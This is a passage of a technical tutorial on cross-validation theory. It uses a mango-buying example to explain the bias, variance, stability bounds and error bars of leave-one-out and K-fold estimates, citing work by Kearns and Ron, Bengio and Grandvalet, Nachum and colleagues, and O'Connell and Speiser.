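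Someone who will use a particular model wants $R(\hat h)$, and someone recommending an algorithm wants $r(n)$. Hardly anyone wants $\bar R$, the average risk of the models trained in K-fold cross-validation, because people usually discard those models. An exception is the procedure in *Beating the Hold-Out*, by Blum, Kalai and Langford. It keeps the models and picks one at random for each new prediction, so its risk is $\bar R$.

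Unbiasedness concerns averages over samples: $\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{loo}}]=\mathbb{E}[\bar R]=r(n-1)$. Lei connects this to $R(\hat h)$ on a particular sample through four approximations, none of which follows from unbiasedness. The leave-one-out error has to be close to $\bar R$, $\bar R$ to $r(n-1)$, $r(n-1)$ to $r(n)$, and $r(n)$ to $R(\hat h)$.

People often support a claim about one quantity with evidence about another. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the example of a claim in a paper that logistic regression performs well on some problem. That claim is about $r(n)$, but the usual evidence for it is the hold-out error of a single fitted model.

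The example of predicting a mango's weight by the average of ten others shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose the ten weights have a sample variance of 1, which is also the true variance, but their average is 0.5 above the market's true mean.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk of the fitted model, $R(\hat h)=1+0.5^2$ | 1.250 |
| Average risk of the ten leave-one-out models, $\bar R$ | 1.261 |
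| Average risk over all samples, $r(10)$ | 1.100 |
| Leave-one-out error, and $r(9)$ | 1.111 |

If the fitted average had been exactly right, $R(\hat h)$ would have been 1 and the leave-one-out error would still have been 1.111. Adding the same amount to all ten weights changes the fitted average but not the differences between the weights, and the leave-one-out error depends only on those differences.

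### Least squares

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove a similar result for least squares regression with squared error. They assume that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus independent normal noise of constant variance. Given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is then statistically independent of $R(\hat h)$.

Adding a linear function of the inputs to all the labels shifts the least-squares fit on any subset of the data by that same function, so no held-out error changes. We can therefore subtract the full model's predictions from the labels without affecting the estimate, so the estimate depends only on the residuals, the errors of the full fit. $R(\hat h)$ depends only on the fitted coefficients. By a classical result for this model, the coefficients and the residuals are independent given the inputs, so the estimate and $R(\hat h)$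 are too.

Suppose two shoppers have mangoes with identical inputs but independent noise in the labels. According to the theorem, the second shopper's cross-validation estimate would be just as good a guide to the risk of the first shopper's model as the first shopper's own estimate.

Bates and colleagues simulated 100 points with 20 normal features, repeating the labels 2,000 times for each set of inputs. As the theorem predicts, the estimate had a lower mean squared error for the average risk given the inputs than for $R(\hat h)$. For the same sizes and noise variance 1, we can calculate that $r(100)=1+\frac{20}{79}\approx1.253$ and that $R(\hat h)$ varies around it with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The leave-one-out error has a standard deviation of about 0.20, so it is typically off by 0.20 as an estimate of $r(100)$ and by 0.22 as an estimate of $R(\hat h)$, the risk of the fitted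 model. The difference is small because most of the error in both cases is the noise of the estimate itself.

Nearly all the variance of $R(\hat h)$ comes from label noise, which contributes 0.0081, while the inputs contribute 0.0001. Bates and colleagues show that when the numbers of points and features grow in proportion, the label contribution shrinks like $1/n$ and the input contribution like $1/n^2$, and the correlation between the estimate and $R(\hat h)$ tends to zero. In their simulations, the distances that should shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ had fitted slopes of −0.46 and −0.50 on logarithmic axes, and the distance that should shrink like $1/n$ had a slope of −1.01. If the number of features stays fixed, the gaps between the targets soon become negligible compared with the estimate's own error.

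The theorem also covers a single split followed by retraining on all the data, the bootstrap, and Mallows' $C_p$, which adds an estimate of the optimism to the training error. All of these depend only on the residuals. Exact independence is special to this setting, although Bates and colleagues cite earlier authors who had noticed that cross-validation tracks the fitted model's risk only weakly. Bates and colleagues also found the usual error bars too narrow. In a logistic regression with 90 points and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss 10% of the time missed 31%.

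### An unbiased estimate that is always wrong

The leave-one-out error was at least roughly right in the least squares example, but it isn't always. Blum and colleagues describe a rule, which they credit to Kearns and Ron, that predicts "good" for every mango if the number of good mangoes in the training set is even, and "bad" if it is odd. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips. Any prediction is then wrong with probability one half, so $R(\hat h)$, $\bar R$ and $r(n)$ are all 0.5.

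Suppose the shopper's whole sample contains an even number of good mangoes. If she leaves out a good one, an odd number of good mangoes remain and the rule predicts "bad". If she leaves out a bad one, the number of good mangoes is still even and the rule predicts "good". Every prediction is wrong, so the leave-one-out error is 1.

Now suppose the number of good mangoes is odd. Leaving out a good mango makes it even, so the rule predicts "good", and leaving out a bad one keeps it odd, so the rule predicts "bad". Every prediction is right, so the leave-one-out error is 0.

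Each case has probability one half, so the estimate averages 0.5, as unbiasedness requires, but it is off by 0.5 on every sample, however large. Training 200 models gives the shopper no more information than training one model and testing it on a single mango. The training error would be a much better estimate here, because with 200 mangoes it is typically within 0.04 of one half.

*Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (Kearns and Ron, 1997) gives an example that does not need random labels. In mango terms, every mango is good and carries a random number from 00 to 99. To judge a new mango, the rule adds its number to the sum of the training numbers and takes the last two digits of the total. It predicts "bad" if they are below 50 and "good" otherwise, so its risk is always 0.5. When the shopper leaves out any mango, adding its number to the sum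 of the others gives the same total. Every left-out mango therefore gets the same prediction, and the leave-one-out error is again 0 or 1.

### Kinds of stability

In both examples, removing a single mango can reverse the model's predictions. Stability conditions exclude this, and they differ in what has to stay nearly the same:

- *Hypothesis stability* requires the loss on a new point $Z$ to change little on average, so that $\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\,|\ell(A(S),Z)-\ell(A(S_{-i}),Z)|$ is small.
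- *Error stability* requires only that the risk changes little, so that $|R(A(S))-R(A(S_{-i}))|$ is usually small.
- *Uniform stability* requires the loss to change little for every possible sample, every removed point and every test point.

Uniform stability implies hypothesis stability, which implies error stability. The parity rule has perfect error stability, since its risk is always 0.5. But removing a good mango reverses all its predictions, so $\varepsilon=0.5$.

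Some authors replace a training point instead of removing it. Lei shows that replacing a point changes the loss by at most twice as much as removing one, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. But a small change under replacement doesn't guarantee a small change under removal. For example, an algorithm could predict the average weight when trained on an odd number of mangoes and one tonne when trained on an even number. Replacing a mango barely changes the prediction, but removing one switches it between the average and one tonne.

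### A bound from hypothesis stability

Lei's Theorem 2.5 says that if the algorithm is symmetric, the data are i.i.d. and the loss lies between 0 and $B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat R_{\text{loo}}-R(\hat h)\big)^2\le\frac{B^2}n+6B\varepsilon.$$

The target is the risk of the model trained on all $n$ points, which is what the shopper usually wants.

To prove it, write $L$ for the leave-one-out error and $R$ for $R(\hat h)$, and expand the square:

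$$\mathbb{E}(L-R)^2=\big(\mathbb{E}R^2-\mathbb{E}RL\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}L^2-\mathbb{E}RL\big).$$

Each expectation on the right involves products of two losses. If adding or removing one training mango made no difference, every product of losses on two different mangoes would have the same expectation, because both mangoes would in effect be scored by a model trained on neither. Everything would then cancel except the $n$ terms in $L^2$ that are squares of a single loss, which contribute at most $B^2/n$. Stability limits how far the actual expectations are from this ideal case.

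Let $T$ be the sample without $Z_1$, let $Z$ and $Z'$ be new mangoes, and write $\ell_T(z)$ for the loss at $z$ of the model trained on $T$. Then $\mathbb{E}R^2=\mathbb{E}[\ell_{T+Z_1}(Z)\,\ell_{T+Z_1}(Z')]$. Swapping the names of $Z_1$ and $Z'$ changes nothing, so

$$\mathbb{E}R^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{T+Z'}(Z)\,\ell_{T+Z'}(Z_1)\big],\qquad \mathbb{E}RL=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{T+Z_1}(Z)\,\ell_T(Z_1)\big].$$

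We can turn the left-hand product into the right-hand one by removing $Z'$ from the second factor's training set, then removing $Z'$ from the first factor's training set and adding $Z_1$ to it. Each of these three changes alters the expected product by at most $B\varepsilon$. A similar swap handles the products of different losses in $L^2$ with three more changes, so the total is at most $6B\varepsilon$.

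For nearest neighbours we can bound $\varepsilon$ by symmetry. A new mango's nearest neighbour is equally likely to be any of the $n$ training mangoes, so removing one of them changes the prediction with probability at most $1/n$. For a vote among ten neighbours, the probability is at most $10/n$. With the 0-or-1 loss, the theorem then guarantees these root mean squared errors:

| Rule | $\varepsilon$ at most | 200 mangoes | 10,000 mangoes |
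|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| One nearest neighbour | $1/n$ | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | $10/n$ | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Parity rule | $0.5$ | 1.73 | 1.73 |

One-nearest-neighbour has a training error of 0 whatever its risk, but its leave-one-out error is provably close to its risk for large samples. The bound for ten neighbours is loose, because removing one of the ten rarely changes the prediction. The bound for the parity rule is uninformative because it is at least 1, and any estimate between 0 and 1 is already within 1 of the risk.

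Theorem 2.5 closely resembles earlier bounds by Devroye and Wagner and by Rakhlin and colleagues. But Lei's full version also allows unbounded losses, such as squared error, if their average square is bounded and the changes are small in root mean square.

A bound on the mean squared error gives only a weak guarantee against large errors. For one-nearest-neighbour with 10,000 mangoes, it limits the probability of being off by more than 0.1 to 7%. Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained much stronger guarantees in 2002 from uniform stability. In Lei's presentation, if removing a point can never change any loss by more than $\varepsilon$, then

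$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_{\text{loo}}-r(n-1)|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{n(B/n+2\varepsilon)^2}\right).$$

With $B=1$, $\varepsilon=1/n$ and 10,000 points, an error of 0.1 has probability below one in a billion. The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, whereas Theorem 2.5 requires only that $\varepsilon$ tend to zero. Rakhlin and colleagues recall that methods that penalize large functions with weight $\lambda$, such as kernel ridge regression, qualify because replacing a point changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by $\lambda n$.

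No classifier that learns from its data is uniformly stable under the 0-or-1 loss. If two samples lead to different predictions for some input, we can turn one sample into the other by replacing one point at a time. At some step the prediction flips and the loss changes by 1. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2019) recovers exponential bounds from a weaker condition that depends on the distribution of the data. Its results include ridge regression with unbounded labels, which is also not uniformly stable.

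### Sanity-check bounds

An algorithm that minimises training error may not have hypothesis stability. Suppose two very different lines across the shopper's square have almost the same risk. Adding one mango to the training data may switch the algorithm's choice from one line to the other, which changes many predictions but hardly affects the risk. Kearns and Ron introduced error stability for such cases. They wanted to show at least that leave-one-out is never much worse than the training error as an estimate of the risk, and called this a sanity check.

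For an algorithm that minimises training error over rules of VC dimension $d$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat R_{\text{loo}}-R(\hat h)|\le\frac8\delta\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)(\ln(9n/d)+2)}n}.$$

When an algorithm picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes, any training example that rule misclassifies is also misclassified by the rule chosen without it. Otherwise the second rule would make fewer mistakes on the full sample. The leave-one-out error is therefore at least the training error, which is close to the risk in large samples when the VC dimension is finite. So the leave-one-out error is almost never much too low, and because it is unbiased, it can't often be much too high either. The same argument extends to algorithms that pick a rule at random and favour those with fewer training mistakes, if their error stability is good enough.

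The guarantee is very weak in practice. For straight lines and $\delta=0.05$, the bound falls to 0.1 only with about 230 million mangoes. The bound that Kearns and Ron quote for the training error is already 0.12 with 10,000. The factor $1/\delta$ accounts for most of the difference, and they show that some factor of this kind is unavoidable. When the shopper chooses between "all good" and "all bad" on coin-flip labels, an evenly split sample gives a leave-one-out error of 1. An even split has probability 0.8% with 10,000 mangoes, and this probability shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

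### Is stability necessary?

The parity rule shows that error stability alone is not enough. Kearns and Ron also claimed that it is necessary. They state in Theorem 5.3 that if removing a point changes the risk by at least $\beta_2$ with probability more than $\beta_1$, then the leave-one-out error is off by at least $\tau$ with probability at least $\beta_1\beta_2/2-\tau$.

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) found in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* that this theorem is false. The theorem's proof uses the samples on which the risk changes by $\beta_2$ in one direction to derive an average change of at least $\beta_1\beta_2/2$. But the risk may change in the opposite direction on other samples, and the changes can cancel.

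In their counterexample, colour is uniform between 0 and 1, and a mango is good exactly when its colour exceeds one half. Trained on $n-1$ mangoes, the algorithm produces a model that labels every mango bad. Trained on $n$ mangoes, a share $p$ of them good, it produces a model $\hat h$ that labels a mango good if its colour lies between $\frac{1-p}2$ and $1-\frac p2$. This model errs with probability $p$, so $R(\hat h) = p$. The leave-one-out error is also $p$, because the models trained on $n-1$ mangoes misclassify only the good ones. The estimate therefore equals $R(\hat h)$ on every sample, although removing a mango changes the risk from $p$ to one half.

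That change is typically only about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, but the theorem can fail for algorithms with large instability. Suppose an algorithm uses the rule that adds up the mangoes' numbers only for training sets of size $n-1$. Given $n$ mangoes, it calls every mango bad if the last two digits of the total are below 50, and every mango good otherwise. All mangoes are good, so $R(\hat h)$ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The leave-one-out error takes the same values, so it equals the risk on every sample. Yet removing any mango changes the risk by one half, however large $n$ is. If the theorem held here, the leave-one-out error would differ from the risk by 0.1 or more at least 15% of the time.

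Such algorithms are contrived, and Nachum and colleagues prove a weaker claim that excludes them. They measure instability by $\mathbb{E}(\bar R-R(\hat h))^2$, the mean squared gap between the average risk of the models trained during cross-validation and the risk of the final model. If the risks of fitted models vary little from sample to sample, the estimate's mean squared error can't be much smaller than this gap. In the example with the numbered mangoes, $R(\hat h)$ is 0 or 1 depending on the sample, so this condition fails.

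### Can the data show that an algorithm is stable?

For nearest neighbours and ridge regression we can prove stability. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) points out that many modern algorithms are too complex for such proofs, and studies what we could learn by running them. A *black-box test*, such as cross-validation, may train the algorithm on any data sets, including simulated ones, and examine the results, but it can't use the algorithm's code.

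Luo and Barber prove that such tests can provide little information about $r(n)$ unless the number of available data points is many times $n$. For example, suppose one mango in 2,000 belongs to a rare variety, and the algorithm returns a model that is always wrong if its training set contains one. Otherwise the model has a risk of 0.1. A sample of 200 includes the rare variety with probability 0.095, so $r(200)\approx0.186$. About nine in ten shoppers have no such mango and get leave-one-out errors around 0.1. The rest get errors close to 1. The estimate is unbiased for $r(199)$, which is almost the same as $r(200)$, but few individual estimates are close to either value. A shopper whose sample lacks the rare variety can't discover the problem by rerunning the algorithm on her own mangoes, no matter how many times she does it.

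Each shopper gets a good estimate of the risk of her own model, the reverse of what happens in least squares. Removing a random mango almost never matters, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0004, and Theorem 2.5 limits the root mean squared distance between the leave-one-out estimate and $R(\hat h)$ to 0.09. Hypothesis stability can make leave-one-out accurate for the fitted model while leaving $r(n)$ unknown. Luo and Barber show more generally that assuming stability does not make $r(n)$ testable, unless the stability is so strong that the fitted models are essentially the same for every sample. They prove similar limits for deciding which of two algorithms is better.

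Testing stability has the same problem, since a shopper who has never seen the rare variety can't know that one more mango might greatly change her algorithm's predictions. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) shows that testing stability is hard with limited computation, even with access to the formula of every fitted model. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári consider it an advantage of hypothesis stability that we can estimate it from a finite sample. We can do so by training with and without a few points and comparing the predictions, but the result is another average that may miss rare events, so it can reveal instability but can't rule it out.

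If the shopper needs a guarantee about her fitted model but can't prove that her algorithm is stable, she can hold out some mangoes and test the model on them. This doesn't require stability, as long as she doesn't retrain on those mangoes afterwards.

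## K-fold cross-validation: dependence between folds, the number of folds and error bars

K-fold cross-validation tests on all $n$ mangoes, while a single hold-out set contains only some of them. However, each of the $K$ models is trained on fewer than $n$ mangoes, and the models' errors are not independent. The choice of $K$ affects both problems.

### Bias from smaller training sets

K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for $r(n-n/K)$, while a shopper who retrains on all her mangoes wants $r(n)$ or the risk of that one model. When she predicts a mango's weight by the average of $m$ others, $r(m)=1+1/m$, so the bias relative to $r(n)$ is

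$$r(n-n/K)-r(n)=\frac{1}{(K-1)\,n}.$$

With ten mangoes, the bias is 0.1 for $K=2$, 0.025 for $K=5$ and 0.011 for $K=10$. With 200 mangoes and ten folds, it is about 0.0006, far smaller than the estimate's standard deviation of 0.1 (for normally distributed weights).

The bias can be much larger if the algorithm's risk falls suddenly as the training set grows. Nachum and colleagues analyse an algorithm that learns sums in modular arithmetic. Suppose each input consists of 190 random whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the label is a weighted sum of them modulo 101, with unknown weights. The algorithm picks at random among all the weighted sums that fit its training data. With 200 data points, almost certainly only the true sum fits, so the final model has a risk of 0. But ten-fold cross-validation trains on 180 points, which leave at least $101^{10}$ sums that fit, and any wrong sum is wrong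 on 100 out of every 101 inputs. The estimate is therefore about 0.99. Leave-one-out trains on 199 points and almost always estimates the risk correctly.

### Where the dependence comes from

Write $b=n/K$ for the number of mangoes in a fold and $L_k$ for the average loss on fold $k$. If the data are i.i.d. and the algorithm is symmetric, all folds have the same variance and all pairs of folds have the same covariance, so

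$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_K)=\frac1K\mathrm{Var}(L_1)+\frac{K-1}K\mathrm{Cov}(L_1,L_2).$$

Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, break this down to single mangoes. Only three numbers matter: the variance $\sigma^2$ of one held-out loss, the covariance $\omega$ between two losses in the same fold, and the covariance $\gamma$ between two losses in different folds. In these terms,

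$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_K)=\frac{\sigma^2+(b-1)\,\omega+(n-b)\,\gamma}{n}.$$

Losses in the same fold are related because they come from the same model, so a poor model raises them all. Losses for two mangoes in different folds are related because their models are trained on some of the same mangoes, and because each of the two mangoes helps train the model that predicts the other.

We can calculate the effect of each if the weights are normally distributed with variance 1. Suppose mangoes $i$ and $j$ are in different folds, and each model averages $t=n-b$ weights. Because each mango helps to predict the other, the covariance between their prediction errors includes $-\frac1t$ twice. The $n-2b$ mangoes that both models use add $(n-2b)/t^2$. The total is $-n/t^2$. For normal variables with mean zero, the covariance between the squares is twice the square of the covariance, so $\gamma=2n^2/t^4$.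 With ten mangoes, this gives:

| $K$ | Covariance $\gamma$ | Variance of one fold's estimate | Variance of the K-fold estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.640 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 1.281 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 2.469 | 0.274 |

Here the covariance is largest with two folds, even though their training sets have no mangoes in common. It comes entirely from using each half of the data to predict the other half. With more folds, the training sets overlap, which contributes covariance of the opposite sign and cancels part of this effect. This contradicts the common argument that more folds mean more covariance because the training sets overlap more.

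### Why K folds are at least as good as one

Whatever the covariances are, averaging over folds can't make the estimate worse than a single fold, provided that we choose the right target. Blum and colleagues proved this in 1999. Let $h_k$ be the model trained without fold $k$, and let $D_k=L_k-R(h_k)$ be the error of that fold's estimate. The K-fold estimate minus $\bar R$, the average risk of the $K$ models, is the average of the $D_k$. For any power $p\ge1$, the function $|x|^p$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

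$$\big|\hat R_K-\bar R\big|^p=\left|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K D_k\right|^p\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K|D_k|^p.$$

Each $D_k$ has the same distribution, because it comes from training on $n-b$ independent mangoes and testing on $b$ others. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big|\hat R_K-\bar R\big|^p\le\mathbb{E}|D_1|^p,$$

and the right-hand side is the error of a single hold-out of size $n/K$. With $p=2$, this compares mean squared errors.

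The proof doesn't require stability, but it concerns $\bar R$, the risk of Blum and colleagues' randomised final model. The theorem doesn't cover a model retrained on all the mangoes.

K-fold is strictly better than the single hold-out if $2<K<n$, the algorithm ignores the order of its training data, the set of possible examples is finite and the hold-out isn't always exactly right. Equality in Jensen's inequality would require all the $D_k$ to be equal on every data set. Suppose they were, and the shopper swapped a mango in fold 1 with one in fold 2. The model for fold 3 would have the same training and test mangoes as before, so $D_3$ would not change, and neither would $D_1$ and $D_2$, since they equal $D_3$. Blum and colleagues show that this is possible only if every hold-out estimate is exactly right.

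With only two folds, there is no third fold to compare with, and averaging the two error estimates may be no better than using one. Suppose every mango is good, and half the mangoes at the market come from the east side of a road and half from the west. If a share $p$ of the training mangoes come from the east, the algorithm labels an eastern mango bad with probability $p$ and a western one bad with probability $1-p$. If the shares in the two folds are $p_1$ and $p_2$, training on either fold and testing on the other gives an average error of $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, so both folds give the same estimate.

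Averaging $K$ unrelated errors would divide the mean squared error by $K$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a particular improvement. Nachum and colleagues construct an algorithm for which averaging helps much less. It switches between predicting "all good" and "all bad" every time the number of good training mangoes passes another multiple of $\sqrt b$. On coin-flip labels with large folds, ten-fold cross-validation has about a quarter of the mean squared error of one fold, instead of a tenth. Even with many more folds, the ratio stays above about a sixth.

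### The majority rule

Nachum and colleagues also study the risk of the model $\hat h$ trained on all $n$ points. For a symmetric algorithm, they write the mean squared error as

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat R_K-R(\hat h)\big)^2=\mathbb{E}\big(\bar R-R(\hat h)\big)^2+\frac{K-1}K\mathrm{Cov}(L_1,L_2)+\frac{\bar\sigma^2}n+C.$$

The first term is the instability of the risk, which makes ten-fold cross-validation fail in the modular arithmetic example. The third is the error that would remain with $n$ independent test points. Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a fitted model's loss on a new point. The correction $C$ is small if fitted models have nearly the same risk whatever sample they are trained on.

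To isolate the covariance term, they use the *majority rule*, which calls every mango good if more than half the training mangoes are good, and otherwise calls every mango bad. If the labels are fair coin flips, every fitted model has a risk of 0.5. The instability and the correction are both zero, and what remains is $\frac1{4n}$ plus the covariance term. Their exact formula for the covariance gives these values for 200 mangoes:

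| $K$ | Covariance between folds | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 0.0142 | 0.124 |

An independent test set of 200 mangoes would have an error of 0.035.

To see why fewer folds help, suppose the sample contains exactly 100 good mangoes and 100 bad ones, which happens 5.6% of the time. The leave-one-out error is then 1, as it was for ten evenly split mangoes. If the shopper instead uses two folds of 100, the first might contain 54 good mangoes and the second 46. The model trained on the first fold predicts "good" and is wrong about the 54 bad mangoes in the second. The model trained on the second predicts "bad" and is wrong about the 54 good mangoes in the first. The estimate is 0.54, which is close to the true risk. Leaving out a large fold changes the majority more often than leaving out one mango, but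 the resulting error in the estimate is much smaller.

For large $n$, the covariance is smallest with three folds. The mean squared error is slightly lower with two, because the covariance is weighted by $\frac{K-1}K$, which increases with $K$. As $K$ grows, the mean squared error grows in proportion to $\sqrt K/n$.

This example gives a lower bound for every algorithm that minimises training error over rules that can label some mango either way. Nachum and colleagues imagine a market where every mango looks exactly like that one and has a coin-flip label. The rule with the fewest training mistakes must then give the majority label, so the algorithm behaves like the majority rule. Hence, for some constant $c>0$,

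$$\max_P\;\mathbb{E}\big(\hat R_K-R(\hat h)\big)^2\ge c\,\frac{\sqrt K}n,$$

where the maximum is over populations. For leave-one-out the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$, much worse than the $1/n$ of an independent test set. Nachum and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm can reach the rate $1/n$, but this is only true if the number of folds grows with the sample. If $K$ is fixed at 3, the bound is itself of order $1/n$, and the majority rule achieves that rate on coin-flip labels.

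### An exact identity for the variance

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They start from the fact that each mango affects the estimate both when the shopper tests on it and when she trains on it. Suppose each model trains on $t=n-n/K$ mangoes. For a mango $z$, define

$$v(z)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S_t),z),\qquad \tau(z)=t\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R(A(S_t))\mid Z_1=z]-r(t)\big).$$

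Here $v(z)$ is the expected loss on $z$ of a model trained on other mangoes. The quantity $\tau(z)$ measures how much having $z$ in the training set changes the expected risk, multiplied by $t$ because one mango's influence usually shrinks like $1/t$. For i.i.d. data and a symmetric algorithm, the K-fold estimate is

$$\hat R_K=r(t)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(v(Z_i)-r(t)+\tau(Z_i)\big)+J,$$

where $J$ contains all the effects that depend jointly on two or more mangoes. $J$ is uncorrelated with the sum, so

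$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_K)=\frac{V_t}n+\mathrm{Var}(J),\qquad V_t=\mathrm{Var}\big(v(Z)+\tau(Z)\big).$$

This is exact for every sample size. O'Connell and Speiser also split the variance of $J$ into contributions from pairs, triples and larger groups.

The overlap between training sets doesn't appear in the first term. With more folds, each mango is in a larger share of the training sets, $\frac{K-1}K$, but makes up a smaller share of each set it is in, $\frac{K}{(K-1)n}$. The product of these shares is always $\frac1n$. So $K$ affects the first term only through the training size $t$, and the effect disappears in large samples if $V_t$ converges. If the variance of $J$ also shrinks faster than $1/n$, the variance of the estimate is approximately $V_\infty/n$ for every fixed $K$. With 200 normal weights, for example, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.103 with two folds and 0.101 with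 ten folds or leave-one-out.

The smaller differences favour leave-one-out, and we can calculate them for the ten normal weights. Averaging the K-fold estimate over every way of dividing the mangoes into folds gives $(1+\frac1t)s^2$, where $s^2$ is the sample variance. This average has variance $\frac29(1+\frac1t)^2$, which O'Connell and Speiser call the *sampling variance* because it comes only from the choice of mangoes. The rest of the K-fold estimate's variance is *split noise*, which comes from dividing the mangoes at random.

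| $K$ | Sampling variance | Split noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.281 | 0.014 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 0.274 | 0 | 0.274 |

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds and averaging the results reduces only the split noise. If the shopper has time to train ten models, running two-fold cross-validation five times gives a variance of 0.352, and running five-fold cross-validation twice gives 0.288. Leave-one-out also trains ten models and has a variance of 0.274.

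O'Connell and Speiser prove that leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme, up to terms smaller than $1/n^2$, if $V_t$ does not increase with the training size and the joint effects are small and well behaved. If the interaction between testing on one mango and training on another also has the right sign, the best use of a fixed number of fits is a single run with as many folds as possible. They acknowledge that neither condition holds for every algorithm, although they think a well-behaved learner's $V_t$ should not rise with more training data.

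Ten folds are also much better than ten independent random splits that each hold out 10% of the data. With random splits, about 35% of the mangoes are never in a test set, while others are in several. For a model that doesn't depend on the training data, this uneven coverage makes the variance of the estimate 90% higher than with ten folds.

To check the theory, O'Connell and Speiser simulated a kernel smoother, which predicts by a weighted average of nearby points, with samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 points. For each case, they compared the predicted variances with those measured over 100,000 data sets. When they included the effects of pairs, the ratio of measured to predicted total variance was between 0.992 and 1.060. Without those effects, the prediction was off by up to 23%. At 250 points, the variance of both the squared error and the *Brier score* (the squared error of a predicted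 probability) fell steadily as the number of folds increased from two to leave-one-out.

The pattern changes for the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier scores a random good mango above a random bad one. K-fold cross-validation compares only mangoes in the same fold. With 100 good mangoes and 100 bad ones, ten folds cover 1,000 of the 10,000 good-bad pairs, and more folds cover fewer. In the simulations, five folds gave a lower variance than ten at every sample size. Leave-one-out can't estimate the AUC in this way because a fold of one mango contains no pairs. Leave-pair-out holds out each pair in turn, so it compares all of them, but it requires 10,000 fits.

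### How both results can hold

Nachum and colleagues measure how far the cross-validation estimate is from $R(\hat h)$, the risk of the model trained on all the data, while O'Connell and Speiser measure its variance around $r(t)$. The difference matters in the modular arithmetic example, where ten-fold cross-validation gives almost the same estimate on every sample, so its variance is tiny, but the estimate is wrong for the final model.

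The joint effects explain the majority rule's behaviour. The difference in targets can't, because on coin-flip labels $R(\hat h)$ and $r(t)$ are both 0.5, so the mean squared error is the variance. If the training set has an odd number of mangoes, "good" and "bad" are equally likely predictions, so $v(z)=\frac12$ for every mango. Every model's risk is 0.5, so $\tau(z)=0$. The first-order variance $V_t$ is therefore zero, and all the variance comes from $J$. The exact identity still holds, but the variance of $J$ is at least $\frac1{4n}$, so it does not shrink faster than $1/n$. This violates a condition of the theorems that $K$ hardly matters and that leave-one-out is best.

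A small change to the population restores the condition. If 70% of the mangoes are good, good mangoes almost always remain the majority in a sample of 200, whichever fold the shopper leaves out. The cross-validation estimate is then the share of bad mangoes in the sample for every $K$, with a standard deviation of 0.032. Nachum and colleagues' lower bound is for the worst population for each algorithm, and an evenly divided population is enough to produce $\sqrt K/n$. O'Connell and Speiser consider a population where individual mangoes account for most of the variance.

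A shopper usually can't tell which case she is in. Few folds are safer if small changes in the data could switch her algorithm between two very different models, and many folds are safer if it needs nearly all the data to learn anything. Ten folds is a reasonable default because it loses little in either the majority example or the weight example, but it would still fail on the modular sums.

### Why one run cannot give an unbiased error bar

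The usual error bar for an average of $n$ independent losses is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. Cross-validation losses are dependent, so this error bar can be too small. For the ten normal weights, the usual formula gives an average variance estimate of 0.267 for two-fold cross-validation, but the true variance is 0.480. For leave-one-out, the average estimate is 0.244 and the true variance is 0.274.

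Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based only on the held-out losses can give an unbiased estimate of this variance for every population. They first show that any terms other than products of two losses would bring in quantities on which the variance does not depend, so an unbiased estimator can use only such products. Let $\mu$ be the expected loss. The expected square of a loss is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, the expected product of two losses in the same fold is $\omega+\mu^2$, and for different folds it is $\gamma+\mu^2$. Any estimator built from these products therefore has an expectation of the form

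$$a_1(\sigma^2+\mu^2)+a_2(\omega+\mu^2)+a_3(\gamma+\mu^2).$$

For this to equal the variance of $\hat R_K$ whatever the values of $\sigma^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$, we need

$$a_1=\frac1n,\qquad a_2=\frac{b-1}n,\qquad a_3=\frac{n-b}n.$$

These add up to 1. But the variance doesn't depend on $\mu$, so they would have to add up to 0, which is impossible.

If bad luck raises all the losses together, a single run looks the same as it would if the true risk were higher. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because every repetition uses the same mangoes. The spread between repetitions measures only the noise from how the data are split, and for leave-one-out it is zero because every repetition gives the same answer.

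### Central limit theorems

An error bar can be useful without being unbiased, and it is easier to find one for a different target. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, aim for $\bar R$, the average risk of the $K$ models. They prove a central limit theorem, which says that the estimate's error has an approximately normal distribution in large samples:

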